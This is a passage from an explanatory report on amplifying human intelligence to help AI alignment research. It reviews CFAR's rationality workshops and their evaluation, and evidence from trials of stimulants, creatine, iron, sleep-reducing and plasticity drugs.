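| Strong, +3 SDs | 100,000 | about 16,200 | 51 times |

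Per user, the strong method produces almost 800 times as many additional people above an IQ of 160 as the weak one. Benson-Tilsen's rougher rule is that a weak method needs at least 100 times as many users to have the same effect on the top of the distribution.

This assumes that the bell curve holds at the extremes, that the method works equally well on everyone, and that users are a random sample of the population. If a drug helped average people but did nothing for anyone above 145, the factor of 7 would disappear, because the drug would lift nobody past 160. A central question for the drug trials is therefore whether capable people benefit as much as others.

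Assuming that users are random makes weak methods look worse than they might be for the pessimists' purpose, which is to help particular researchers, many of them already very able. In a population of 10 million, only about 2,300 people start above 152.5. Treating just those people would produce as many above 160 as treating everyone.

A weak method still can't take researchers very far. Raising a researcher's IQ from 155 to 162.5 would bring them to a level that, on the same curve, more than 120,000 living people have already reached. Benson-Tilsen's goal is many people at +7 SDs. Even if everyone on Earth gained half an SD, the curve would predict only about a one-in-three chance that anyone would exceed that level.

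### Knowing that a gain is real

People have to find out that a weak method works before they can spread it. Benson-Tilsen expects the effects to be small, to vary from person to person and perhaps to take months to appear. Cheap intelligence tests make such effects even harder to detect because people improve with practice. Someone who takes a test, tries a supplement for a month and retakes the test may score higher just from having seen that kind of puzzle before. People can also cheat or fool themselves, and he thinks the resulting false reports have made it hard for amateurs to learn from one another.

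A control group that takes the same tests without the treatment corrects for much of the practice effect, but detecting small gains requires a large trial. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.2 SD, or 3 IQ points. It needs about 63 per group for a gain of 0.5 SD, and only a handful for 2.5 SDs. A few friends experimenting on themselves could therefore easily miss the effect of a weak method, though they would almost certainly notice that of a strong one.

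Even a large trial shows only that test scores went up. If the treatment includes mental exercises that resemble the test, people may have learned only the test. Researchers can check for this by using several unfamiliar tests and repeating them months later. But none of these tests measures the ability to find new theories, which is what the pessimists care about.

### How much of this is true by definition?

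Benson-Tilsen says he is dissatisfied with his article. He calls its notion of a weak method "muddled" and suspects some of its arguments may be tautological.

He is partly right. One of his marks of research aimed at a weak method is that there is no good reason to expect a real gain in general intelligence, so such research naturally looks unpromising. When a method does have good evidence behind it, he tends to count it as an early version of a strong one, as he does with embryo selection. If he always did this, no successful weak method could count against him.

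Lead removal and iodised salt are hard to reconcile with his claim, because he recommends both and neither could be developed into a strong method. He could answer that these measures prevent damage, and that his claim is about improving a healthy brain. That narrower claim could be true, but there are too few proven ways of improving healthy adult brains to test it.

His other arguments don't depend on the definition. The arithmetic is correct given its assumptions, and trials can show whether gains level off or add up. He concedes that methods of very different kinds might stack, such as a brain implant and a drug that helps its owner learn to use it. General intelligence may also depend on many separate features of the brain, each needing a slight adjustment. In that case a good combination could produce a medium or even a strong gain, although every component would look disappointing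 alone.

Nobody has made a determined, well-organised and public search for such combinations, and he weakly suspects that one would find something. He also grants that weak methods for adults would work sooner, because the researchers could use them on themselves long before any genetically selected child grew up. If he had five full-time researchers, he would put them all on strong methods. If fifteen were already working on strong methods, he thinks the sixteenth should perhaps try weak ones.

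## Did rationality training produce better alignment researchers?

Long before the pessimists proposed changing anyone's brain, some of them tried to teach people to think better. From 2012 to 2020, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit in the San Francisco Bay Area, held about sixty retreats on how to form accurate beliefs and act on them. By the start of 2017, most of MIRI's staff had attended a workshop. The training was quick, with a standard workshop taking less than five days, but there are doubts about how much it achieved.

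### Origins and methods

Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. In 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to look for a solution, according to Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. The group held a week-long "minicamp" and a longer boot camp that summer. In July it registered a charity called the Feynman Foundation, which became CFAR a year later.

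At a typical workshop, about 25 participants each paid $3,900 to live in a large house with the staff for four and a half days. They took classes, practised in pairs, talked into the evening and worked on their own problems, such as a stalled project or a career choice.

In one technique, goal factoring, a person takes something they do or are thinking of doing, lists everything they hope to get out of it, and looks for a better or easier way to get each item. If they find a replacement for every item and still don't want to switch, they have probably left something off the list. Salamon (2025) applied the method to the workshop itself in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*. Someone who mainly wants a break could go camping with friends, and someone who wants to improve at a particular thing could write regular reviews of their progress.

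The method also works on reluctance. One of CFAR's (2017) case studies of its alumni describes Benya Fallenstein, a researcher MIRI had wanted to hire full-time. She couldn't bring herself to leave her PhD programme and didn't know why. After a CFAR workshop in 2013, she worked through what felt bad about leaving, decided those problems were fixable, and joined MIRI.

Double crux is a technique for two people who disagree. Each looks for a belief that would change their mind about the original question if it turned out to be false. They compare these beliefs until they find one that both their positions depend on, and then investigate it. Suppose two researchers disagree about whether to spend a year on mathematics or on experiments. They may find that both their answers depend on whether today's AI systems resemble future ones closely enough to be worth studying. They can then focus on that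 question, though it is still hard to answer.

### Finding researchers for MIRI

CFAR taught MIRI's staff and soon began training prospective alignment researchers too. In 2015 it ran the first MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a three-week training that MIRI paid for. By 2019 the programme lasted two weeks and had 31 participants, who attempted research, practised double crux and wrote blog posts about their ideas, as CFAR's *August Newsletter* describes. CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* (2019) lists "doing rationality inside a human brain" first among the skills the programme would build. In February 2018, CFAR and MIRI also began a series of workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, and they ran eight in the first year.

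In two posts in December 2016, Salamon made CFAR's connection to AI official. *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (Salamon, 2016) argued that work on AI safety was "bottlenecked more by our collective epistemology" than by a shortage of people who endorsed the cause. By epistemology she meant how well people form beliefs, alone and together. CFAR would therefore concentrate on people who might help, such as machine learning researchers and students in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. It kept its general workshops, partly because it needed the income.

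Some supporters disliked CFAR's new focus on AI risk. One donor feared that it would tempt CFAR to keep only the reasoning methods that led people to worry about AI risk. The donor also pointed out that the focus would make the techniques harder to test, because nobody can easily tell whether AI risk is falling. Others thought that a group would work together better if its members all knew they shared a goal. Salamon promised to give people the information they would want, even if it might lead them to what CFAR considered the wrong conclusion.

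A year later, CFAR (2017) estimated how many people it had influenced. Its staff read alumni's survey answers and counted those who were on a high-impact path, much better than their previous one, and had changed paths in significant part because of CFAR. They found 159 among 894 alumni. Fifteen had worked at or with MIRI, and 28 had taken concrete steps towards a career in technical AI safety but had no job or track record in it yet. Another 19 had worked at other AI or effective altruism organisations, which included DeepMind and OpenAI but also the charity evaluator GiveWell. The number who had moved towards alignment was therefore between 43 and 62, or 5 to 7 percent of alumni. About half of the alumni never answered, so the true number could be higher.

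It is hard to tell how many people went into AI safety because of CFAR. CFAR profiled 22 of its most influential alumni, 12 of whom worked directly on AI safety. All 12 knew about the field before attending, and it was already a major focus for eight of them. By CFAR's own scoring, its AI programmes added about 3.3 times as much impact per participant as its ordinary workshops, but those programmes also attracted people who were already heading towards AI safety work.

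The case studies give some idea of how training compares with recruitment. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, guessed that 5 to 10 percent of MIRI's research output came from CFAR making his staff more effective. MIRI had six research fellows at the time, so this was worth roughly a third to two-thirds of one researcher. Patrick LaVictoire thought that CFAR had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30 to 60 percent. Jessica Taylor guessed there was a 10 to 50 percent chance that she would never have joined without her workshop. If these guesses are right, CFAR's influence on those two decisions alone was worth as much to MIRI as all the training, and it influenced other people's decisions too. Scott Garrabrant, whose work Soares considered MIRI's most important result in five years, rushed through the end of his PhD to join after the 2015 summer programme.

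Benson-Tilsen attended the same programme. He had assumed he would need years of further education before he could contribute, but came away feeling he didn't need to wait for permission. He also said it made him better at research, and named double crux and goal factoring among the techniques that had helped. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists him among that year's research hires. He later had doubts about this kind of method, despite having found it useful.

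### What CFAR measured

In 2012, in an early test of whether its workshops worked, CFAR randomly admitted some applicants and not others. It surveyed both groups then and again about a year later, and also asked their friends about them. The people it admitted reported greater emotional stability and self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to handle problems). The trial was small and measured many things, so one or two of the differences could easily have been due to chance. CFAR also interviewed participants about intellectual topics and had people rate their reasoning, but it dropped this measure because the ratings were unreliable. Dan Keys, who ran CFAR's surveys, later said it was a mistake not to write up the trial at the time.

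The larger study had no control group. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys compared what people reported shortly before a workshop with what they reported about a year later. Of the 196 people who answered the first survey, 135 answered the second. Their average age was 27. The table shows some of the changes, measured in standard deviations, where positive numbers are improvements.

| Measure | Who wrote the questions | Change | Statistically significant? |
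|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and finishing projects | CFAR | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | CFAR | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | CFAR | 0.36 | Yes |
| How often one finds a useful new technique | CFAR | 0.34 | Yes |
| Feeling less stuck in life | CFAR | 0.31 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | Outside psychologists | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | Outside psychologists | 0.19 | Yes |
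| Self-efficacy | Outside psychologists | 0.16 | Yes |
| Logic puzzle | Outside psychologists | 0.19 | No |
| Income | CFAR | 0.05 | No |

The five largest changes are all on questions that CFAR wrote itself. This matters because a workshop can change what people believe the right answer is. Someone who has just spent a weekend being told to plan for obstacles may rate themselves higher on planning for obstacles without doing any more of it. Keys made this point himself and advised readers to put less weight on the answers about planning and emotions.

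People who didn't reply might have benefited less, so for the last two workshops he followed up until 88 percent had replied. Their average improvement was the same as for the whole sample. People who answered after fifteen months had not improved more than those who answered after six, which suggests that the improvement was not just from getting older. These checks make a large error from dropouts or ageing less likely, but they do less to rule out that people sign up for a workshop when they are ready to change their lives anyway. To estimate that effect, he asked five CFAR staff members whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point in their lives, and they disagreed.

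Satisfaction with romantic life rose, mainly because the share of people in a relationship went from 58 to 67 percent. The workshop may have helped, but the increase could also reflect ordinary life changes, since many people in their twenties find a partner in the course of a year.

CFAR could not tell from the measures closest to the quality of someone's thinking whether its workshop helped. It tested for three well-known biases but could not detect them in participants even before the workshop, so it could not test whether the workshop reduced them. It also used a logic puzzle in which Jack is looking at Anne, Anne is looking at George, Jack is married and George is not. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. CFAR gave the puzzle to half the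 participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, so that nobody saw it twice. In the first group 34 percent got it right, compared with 43 percent in the second. With only about 60 people in each group, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The survey had no control group, but it shows that people felt somewhat better about their lives and work a year later, and it makes it fairly plausible that the workshop contributed. This fits individual accounts such as that of Kuhn (2014), who attended in 2013 and wrote that he had stopped forgetting appointments and losing track of correspondence, after earlier attempts to get organised had failed. But CFAR did not measure whether anyone had become better at research. Keys later said that CFAR kept collecting similar data and analysed several workshops together, because a single workshop had too few people to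 separate signal from noise.

### Does training carry over to new problems?

Psychologists have much better evidence on the related question of whether practice at one task improves performance on others. They call this near transfer when the tasks are similar and far transfer when they are quite different. Alignment research would need far transfer, since nobody can practise on the problem itself.

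The evidence on brain training is discouraging. *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) combined 87 publications on exercises such as dual n-back, which the 2011 survey had been undecided about. People got better at tasks like the ones they had practised, but showed no convincing gain in intelligence when the comparison group had also done some kind of training. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala and colleagues, 2019) pooled earlier meta-analyses and added chess, music and video games. The average far-transfer effect was zero after adjusting for placebo effects and publication bias.

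CFAR, though, taught strategies rather than trying to strengthen a general mental ability. Training people to avoid a particular bias is a closer comparison, and the results are more encouraging. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019), Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge gave 290 graduate students a single session on confirmation bias, the habit of looking mainly for evidence that supports what one already believes. Some students had the session before working on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and others had it afterwards. Nobody told them the case was a test. Those trained beforehand were 29 percent less likely to choose the inferior option that confirmed the initial hypothesis.

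The students' training transferred to a new setting, but they only had to avoid one known error in a problem that had a better answer available. Alignment researchers don't know which errors they are making. The result makes it plausible that CFAR helped people make some decisions better, including career decisions, but it provides little evidence about whether a workshop could help someone find an idea nobody has had before.

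### What went wrong

Some early participants had expected far more. One alumnus of a 2011 minicamp agreed that rationality training could make young engineers 10 to 20 percent more productive and give them a social life, but he had hoped to see rationalist tycoons, mayors and Olympic athletes, whose success would draw more people in. Five years later he saw some happy families, an annual party and a couple of research institutes, and said he was very disappointed. Another member of the community replied that it was a significant achievement for those institutes to have helped bring leading AI researchers into the discussion of AI safety.

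Open Philanthropy, one of CFAR's main funders, thought that CFAR had improved little over two years, with the possible exception of the 2015 summer programme, which had been fairly good at recruiting staff for MIRI. It made a final "exit grant" of $375,000 in February 2020.

By then Salamon had begun to question the training itself. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, Salamon (2020) described two kinds of tinkering. One kind teaches people about the world, as when a child whittling a stick learns how wood and a knife behave. In the other, people learn by trial and error to hide things from themselves, such as the fact that they are upset. Groups can do this too, when each person gradually learns what to keep the others from noticing. This is a serious worry for anyone who teaches people to adjust their own minds, because removing a doubt can feel much like resolving it. Salamon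 was not fully satisfied with the distinction, but found it more useful than what she had before.

Five years later, Salamon (2025) was more direct in *What's going on at CFAR?*. She wrote that she had been scared about AI risk all the time. She had judged guests mostly by whether they might do good AI safety work, give money or help spread the culture, and had been too tired to take an interest in what else they knew. She also thought the staff had claimed more authority about how to think than they had earned. Most of CFAR's donations in those years came from people worried about AI risk, who gave because it recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. This gave CFAR a reason to care whether its students reached a particular conclusion, as the donor who objected in 2016 had feared.

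There were also reports of harm. In 2018, CFAR apologised and disbanded the volunteer council that handled disputes among its alumni, because the council had mishandled allegations of sexual harassment and manipulation against a member of the community. When CFAR announced new workshops in 2025, Duncan Sabien, who had worked there for three years, wrote that he would strongly discourage friends and family from going. He said some staff had followed their own agendas, often without telling participants, though he thought this had caused no problem for at least 95 percent of them. He gave no details, so the charge is hard to assess.

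Salamon disagreed. She said she had always felt a duty of care and had generally told people when she had an aim such as recruiting them. She did regret how CFAR had shaped the community as a whole. A colleague largely backed her account but recalled tensions at the workshops for computer scientists, which were openly meant to recruit for MIRI. Another commenter said CFAR's events had often been very helpful but had also damaged people's judgement fairly often, because newcomers had too little say in what the group believed.

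CFAR now advises people with a history of mania or psychosis not to attend its workshops, or at least to ask their psychiatrist first. Salamon wrote that some evidence suggests such workshops can trigger an episode in vulnerable people, as meditation retreats may. Nobody has published how often this happens, so the risk can't be compared with the benefits.

### The revival in 2025 and 2026

CFAR stopped its workshops when the pandemic began and stayed mostly dormant for five years. It came back in September 2025 with a slightly different name, "A Center for Applied Rationality", because it no longer wanted to look like the one official source. It held a workshop in California that November and scheduled another near Austin for January, at $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income. *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Kingsley and pregreene, June 2026) confirmed that both had taken place and announced a third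 for the autumn.

About two-thirds of the material is old. The rest is meant to help people use the techniques without overriding their own instincts and values. At the November workshop, guests spent three and a half hours taking turns as "hero" and "sidekick". The hero worked on anything they liked for about ten minutes while the sidekick helped as directed. Guests rated this above every other activity, and Salamon was relieved that it felt friendly, since similar exercises had once left many people feeling hurried or attacked. All the instructors now work very part-time, partly so that they can consider closing CFAR without losing their livelihoods. At the end of 2025, CFAR did not yet have a proven way to cover its costs.

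Salamon presents the new CFAR's workshops as a gathering for people who enjoy this kind of thinking, and producing alignment researchers is not the organization's main purpose.

### Can anyone check a way of thinking?

Benson-Tilsen objected that methods like CFAR's are hard to check, share or repair because nobody can see another person's thinking. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he adds that some important mental tasks give such poor feedback that people can have the same blind spot for a very long time.

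CFAR's history best supports his point about checking. The interviews that came closest to measuring reasoning were too unreliable to use, and the bias tests found nothing to improve. In 2025, after about 1,900 people had attended CFAR's programmes, Salamon's list of its unsolved puzzles still included what data to collect and how to give people more contact with reality while they experiment on their own minds. She admired the Burning Man festival because people there do such experiments but also have to repair complicated electronics in a desert, and can tell whether their repairs worked.

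He is also partly right that such problems are hard to fix. Sabien complained that CFAR kept fixing one problem with how it treated people and creating another, and Salamon needed years to work out what had bothered her. But the hero-and-sidekick exercise suggests that instructors can improve a class by watching how guests react, even if they can't see what the guests are thinking.

Sharing went better than he implies. Double crux and trigger-action plans, which tie a new habit to a specific cue, spread well beyond the workshops, and CFAR's handbook is free. It is less clear that people learned the skills along with the terms.

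CFAR could have tested its training even though thoughts can't be observed. Sellier and colleagues found an effect by giving their students a problem and reading the answers. CFAR could have set its guests unfamiliar research problems and asked outsiders to grade the results without knowing who had attended. Detecting a small gain would have required roughly 780 people, and CFAR had more than twice that many guests over the years. According to Keys, it did not randomise admissions again for the 2015 study because finding people who wanted to attend and then keeping them away for a year would have been expensive.

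## Do drugs make capable people think better?

People who say that a drug makes them smarter may mean that it restored their thinking to its usual level (for instance after a bad night's sleep), kept them working for longer, or let them solve a problem they couldn't solve before. Alignment pessimists want the last of these, since extra hours help only people who would eventually solve the problem anyway. Most of the drugs are at least quick to try, since pharmacies already sell them.

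### How stimulants work

Healthy people who want to think better mostly use three prescription drugs. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (best known as Ritalin) and dextroamphetamine for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil for narcolepsy, which makes it hard to stay awake during the day.

Methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine and modafinil all affect dopamine and norepinephrine, chemicals that neurons use to signal to one another. After releasing dopamine, a neuron normally takes much of it back through a protein called a transporter. Methylphenidate blocks this transporter and, more weakly, the one for norepinephrine, so both chemicals stay active longer. Dextroamphetamine does the same and also makes neurons release more dopamine. Modafinil blocks the dopamine transporter only weakly and changes the levels of several other chemicals, so its effects are harder to trace.

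Kay, Wheelock and colleagues looked for these effects in brain scans of children aged 8 to 11, 337 of whom had taken a stimulant that morning (*Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, 2025). The scans of those 337 differed from the other children's in regions linked to wakefulness and reward, but not in the networks that direct attention. Children who slept longer had a similar pattern, and five healthy adults showed the same main changes after taking methylphenidate.

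Children with ADHD did better at school and on tests if they took a stimulant, and children who slept too little got better grades if they took one. Well-rested children without ADHD who took a stimulant reacted about a tenth of a second faster, but their grades and test scores were no better. Nobody assigned the children to take the drugs, so other differences between them could explain part of these results. The results still fit the idea that stimulants mainly wake people up and make effort feel worthwhile.

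### Trials in healthy adults

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies in which healthy, rested adults took one of the three drugs and then did laboratory tests. The table gives the average advantage over placebo in standard deviations, and asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Ability | Modafinil | Methylphenidate | Dextroamphetamine |
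|---|---|---|---|
| All tests together | 0.12* | 0.21* | 0.21 |
| Recalling learned material | 0.09 | 0.43* | −0.10 |
| Sustained attention | −0.13 | 0.42* | 1.08 |
| Holding back an automatic response | 0.27 | 0.27* | 0.21 |
| Updating what one has in mind | 0.28* | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Keeping track of locations | 0.21 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Switching between tasks | −0.02 | 0.02 | – |
| Selective attention | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.98 |

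The two large estimates for dextroamphetamine each come from two or three studies, which disagreed so much that the averages mean little. An effect of 0.21 SD would equal about 3 points on an IQ test, but the tests in these studies measure narrower abilities. The real effects may also be smaller, because Roberts and colleagues could not get usable figures from 22 other papers, many of which had found no effect.

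The benefit to memory looks the best supported. *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (Ilieva, Hook and Farah, 2015) pooled 48 studies of methylphenidate and amphetamine with 1,409 participants. The largest effect, about 0.45 SD, was on memory after a delay.

In *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025) gave 75 students 35 minutes to study four short texts on subjects such as Viking settlements, and asked them 60 questions the next day. Students who took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying scored an average of 39.4 out of 72, those who took it before the exam scored 40.9, and those who took only placebos scored 37.8. The differences were not statistically significant, but the title is a little too strong. The students who took the drug before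 the exam scored about a third of an SD above the placebo group, and a trial with 25 people per group would usually miss a true effect of that size.

These averages may also overstate the benefit to capable researchers. According to Kay and colleagues' summary of earlier experiments, poor performers gain most from stimulants, while strong performers gain nothing or get worse, and may wrongly believe they have improved. If that holds for researchers, the people the pessimists most want to help would benefit least.

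### Effort without better solutions

Few of these tests require much thought. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a harder one, the knapsack problem, in which the player has to find the most valuable combination of items whose total weight stays within a limit.

Packing the items with the most value per kilogram first is an obvious method, but it can fail. Suppose the limit is 10 kg and the choices are a 6 kg item worth $9 and two 5 kg items worth $7 each. The 6 kg item has the best ratio, but nothing else fits with it. Packing the other two gives $14. With ten or twelve items, there are too many combinations to try them all, so a player needs a systematic approach.

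Forty healthy volunteers aged 18 to 35 came in four times, at least a week apart. On each visit they took 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo, in a random order, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which. Ninety minutes later they started eight knapsack problems, attempting each one twice with up to four minutes per attempt.

The drugs made people try harder. On methylphenidate, they spent about as long on the easiest problems as on the hardest ones without it. They also moved items in or out of the bag about six more times per attempt on methylphenidate and about seven more on dextroamphetamine. Modafinil's effects on effort were smaller and could have been due to chance.

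The extra effort did not improve people's results. They found the best combination about half the time with or without a drug, and the average value of their bags was slightly lower on the drugs. With all three drugs, each move added less value than on placebo. The first full bag people packed also had less in common with the best one, which suggests they were searching more randomly.

Bowman and colleagues also report that people who made above-average moves on placebo tended to make below-average ones on the drugs, and vice versa. This would be bad news for anyone hoping to enhance the best researchers, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that average quality fell. Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine act in similar ways, yet people who did relatively well on one tended to do badly on the other, which suggests that the individual results are partly noise. The doses were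 also at the high end of medical practice, and the volunteers had never used such drugs.

The results from chess are slightly more favourable. In 2017 Andreas Franke and colleagues gave 39 male players modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine and placebo on different days and had them play 15-minute games against a computer. On all three drugs the players thought for longer and lost more games by running out of time, and overall they did no better. When the researchers excluded the games lost on time, players scored higher on modafinil and methylphenidate than on placebo. This could matter for alignment researchers, who don't work against a chess clock. But the drugs had caused some of those losses, so excluding them makes the drugs look better than they were. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* (2018), which draws lessons from chess, finds "a stark discrepancy" between what people expect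 of such drugs and what the drugs do.

### Caffeine and creatine

Caffeine did about as well as the prescription drugs in a small trial by Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020), *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*. Healthy men took a placebo and one of three drugs. Caffeine improved sustained attention, methylphenidate improved memory a day later, and modafinil had no significant effect on any test. Caffeine and modafinil are more useful to tired people than to rested ones. *Caffeine and modafinil counteract sleep deprivation through distinct neurocognitive pathways* (2026) examined how each protects working memory after lost sleep.

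Creatine, a supplement popular with weightlifters, helps cells replenish their energy quickly. In 2003 Caroline Rae and colleagues found a large improvement in reasoning and memory among 45 vegetarians, who get almost none of it from food. Twenty years later, Julia Sandkühler and colleagues tried to repeat this with 123 people, about half of them vegetarian, who took 5 grams a day for six weeks and a placebo for another six. They estimated a gain of about 1 IQ point on a reasoning test and 2.5 on a memory test. Neither gain was statistically significant, and vegetarians did not benefit more than meat-eaters. Creatine is cheap and safe enough that even a point or two might be worth having.

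### Iron deficiency in the office

Correcting a deficiency might help more than giving a stimulant to a healthy person. In 2022, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who blogs about health and research methods, worked in a California office for people trying to prevent human extinction. Many of her colleagues had become vegan for ethical reasons without thinking much about nutrition, and quite a few complained of fatigue. She used a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund to have some of them tested for deficiencies.

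*Vegan nutrition testing project interim report* describes Van Nostrand's pilot, in which only one of five vegans and near-vegans had a clearly good level of ferritin, the protein that stores iron. She thought the others' ferritin levels could be lowering several of their mental abilities by half a standard deviation. Her 2023 review, *Iron deficiencies are very bad and you should treat them*, considered only controlled experiments that gave people iron, and she found only one she liked that tested thinking. An economist replied that a single study with a huge effect and borderline significance probably overestimates the effect by a lot. Van Nostrand agreed that the evidence was of very low quality.

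She then paid for blood tests for 20 people, most chosen because they were tired or ate little or no meat. The laboratory forgot to run the ferritin test on half of them. In *Lessons learned from offering in office nutritional testing*, she reports that two of the 13 people who sent her their results were anaemic, and about two-thirds of the eight with a ferritin result had low levels by her standard. She had no comparison group, and the sample was too small and unusual to show how common deficiencies are among such workers, or whether veganism causes them.

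Van Nostrand estimated that catching one case of mild anaemia six months early would save two hours of work a day, or 360 hours in total. That would easily justify the 40 hours and $6,000 spent on testing. However, she based the two hours on her own experience of anaemia, and people save that time only if they get treatment. Three months later, neither of the two anaemic people had been treated.

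It still makes sense to offer a tired researcher a blood test. One reader asked whether treating an iron deficiency would lift someone from +3 SDs to +3.5. If it did, the treatment would probably only be restoring ability that the deficiency had suppressed.

### Sleeping less

A drug that safely reduced the need for sleep would not raise that level either, but it could add many working hours. Someone who slept two hours less each night would gain 14 waking hours a week.

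Some families naturally sleep very little, and a drug might be able to reproduce the effect. John Boyle's *Cause area short sleeper genes* describes five mutations in four genes that seem to let people sleep for 4 to 6.5 hours a night and stay healthy. One of the affected genes, DEC2, normally holds back orexin, a brain chemical that keeps people awake, so a drug that imitates orexin might have a similar effect. Boyle gave the idea a 60 percent chance of being workable, but warned that it might be unsafe for adults whose brains had not developed with the mutations.

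*Sleep need reduction therapies* suggests that sleep evolved so that each animal could specialise in one part of the day, a constraint that hardly matters to people with electric light and plenty of food. If so, shortening sleep would be an exception to Algernon's law. A reader on LessWrong objected that evolution tends to attach new functions to old machinery, so sleep may do important work whatever its origin. The reply was that five hours might be enough for this work instead of seven, but nobody in the exchange could say how many hours it needs.

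According to *Orexin and the Quest for more Waking Hours*, one practical obstacle is that regulators approve drugs only to treat illnesses. One such illness is narcolepsy type 1, in which people have lost most of the neurons that make orexin (Rutgers Brain Health Institute, *FDA Approves First Drug to Treat the Orexin Deficit in Narcolepsy*, 2026). In August the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) approved oveporexton, a pill that activates one of the brain's orexin receptors, for adults with this condition. It was available on prescription by November (Kuntz, *Oveporexton Now Available*, 2026).

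The drug works very well for these patients. *Oveporexton Improves Wakefulness and Cataplexy in Narcolepsy Type 1* (Grossi, 2026) describes two 12-week trials that measured how long patients could stay awake in a quiet setting. Up to 69 percent of those on the drug stayed awake for at least 20 minutes, compared with none on placebo. Common side effects were insomnia and frequent urination. The drug replaces an orexin signal that these patients lack, and the trials did not test whether people with normal orexin could sleep less without harm. A drug could also keep people awake without reducing their need for sleep, hiding tiredness while the damage from lost sleep builds up.

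Some enthusiasts ran a small randomised trial of orexin itself (*Null Results From An Orexin RCT*) and found no clear effect. They suggest that they may have had too little data, given too low a dose or stored the orexin badly. To their surprise, they also did not find that short sleep made people think worse. If lost sleep did not lower the scores, orexin had no deficit to reverse, so the trial is weak evidence either way. They planned a larger trial with higher doses.

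### Reopening childhood learning

A more ambitious idea is to give adults back some of a child's ability to rewire the brain. A critical period is a stretch of early life in which experience shapes a brain circuit far more easily than later. If one eye of a young kitten stays shut for a few weeks, the kitten's visual cortex largely stops responding to that eye, and reopening the eye does not fully undo the damage. Shutting an adult cat's eye for as long has little effect.

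These periods end partly because the brain begins to limit change. It does this in part through perineuronal nets, meshes of proteins and sugars that form around certain neurons as a circuit matures and help hold their connections in place. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues used an enzyme to dissolve the nets in the visual cortex of adult rats. Covering one eye then changed the adults' brains much as it changes the brains of young rats.

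The enzyme has to go directly into the brain, so a pill would be much more convenient. One candidate is valproate, an epilepsy drug that also loosens the packaging of DNA and so changes which genes a cell uses. In 2013 Judit Gervain and colleagues tested it on absolute pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing another for comparison. People almost never acquire this ability unless they start music lessons as young children.

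Twenty-four men took valproate or a placebo for about two weeks and practised matching six notes to six people's names. On a test of 18 notes, where guessing would get 3 right, the valproate group averaged about 5 and the placebo group about 3.5. The two groups then swapped treatments and learned a new set of names, and this time valproate gave no advantage. The researchers thought the old names might have interfered with the new ones. That is possible, but a small gain in only one half of a small trial is weak evidence. Even the better group was far from having absolute pitch, which would mean getting nearly every note right.

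Psychedelics are another candidate. In 2023 Gül Dölen's group reported that several psychedelics, including psilocybin and LSD, reopened a period in adult mice when the animals learn readily from social contact. The effect lasted days or weeks after the drug wore off.

None of this comes close to showing that drugs improve research. Children pick up accents and musical notes more easily than adults, but they are not better at inventing theories. The case for these drugs depends on an adult's knowledge and a child's flexibility working well together, which nobody has tested.

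Benson-Tilsen doubts that such a drug could restore connections the brain has already pruned, and worries that it could do damage. A researcher's skills and judgement depend on connections that have stayed stable for years, and loosening them might undo some of what the person has learned. A 2009 rodent experiment by Nadine Gogolla and colleagues gives this some support. Adult animals normally keep a learned fear for life, but training could erase it if the researchers had first dissolved the perineuronal nets. A drug that acted on the whole brain would expose useful memories to erasure as well as unwanted ones.

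### Testing a combination

No existing drug comes close to strong amplification, so the remaining hope is that several small gains of different kinds add up. Creatine, better sleep and a memory drug work differently enough for this to be plausible. Five treatments that each added 0.1 SD would together add 0.5 SD if they didn't interfere with each other.

A trial should begin with the whole package. If the package truly adds 0.5 SD, a trial with about 63 people on it and 63 on placebo would probably detect the gain, while testing one ingredient worth 0.1 SD takes more than 3,000 people. If the package worked, the researchers could then randomly assign each participant either the real version or a placebo of each ingredient, independently of the others. Half the participants would take any given ingredient, so the same number of people needed to test one ingredient could test all five at once.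 Finding out whether two ingredients interfere with each other would take still more people.

The participants would have to be unusually able, well rested and free of deficiencies. Otherwise a positive result might only mean that the package had helped tired people or poor performers. People can often feel a stimulant, which makes blinding difficult, so the placebo group might need something that also raises the heart rate. Having participants take the package for several months would show whether the gain lasts or the body adapts to the package.

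Bowman and colleagues could not predict from standard cognitive tests how a drug would affect someone's performance on the knapsack problems. A good trial would therefore also need to measure performance on blindly graded research problems, like those CFAR could have used.

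## Does stimulating the brain from outside raise intelligence?

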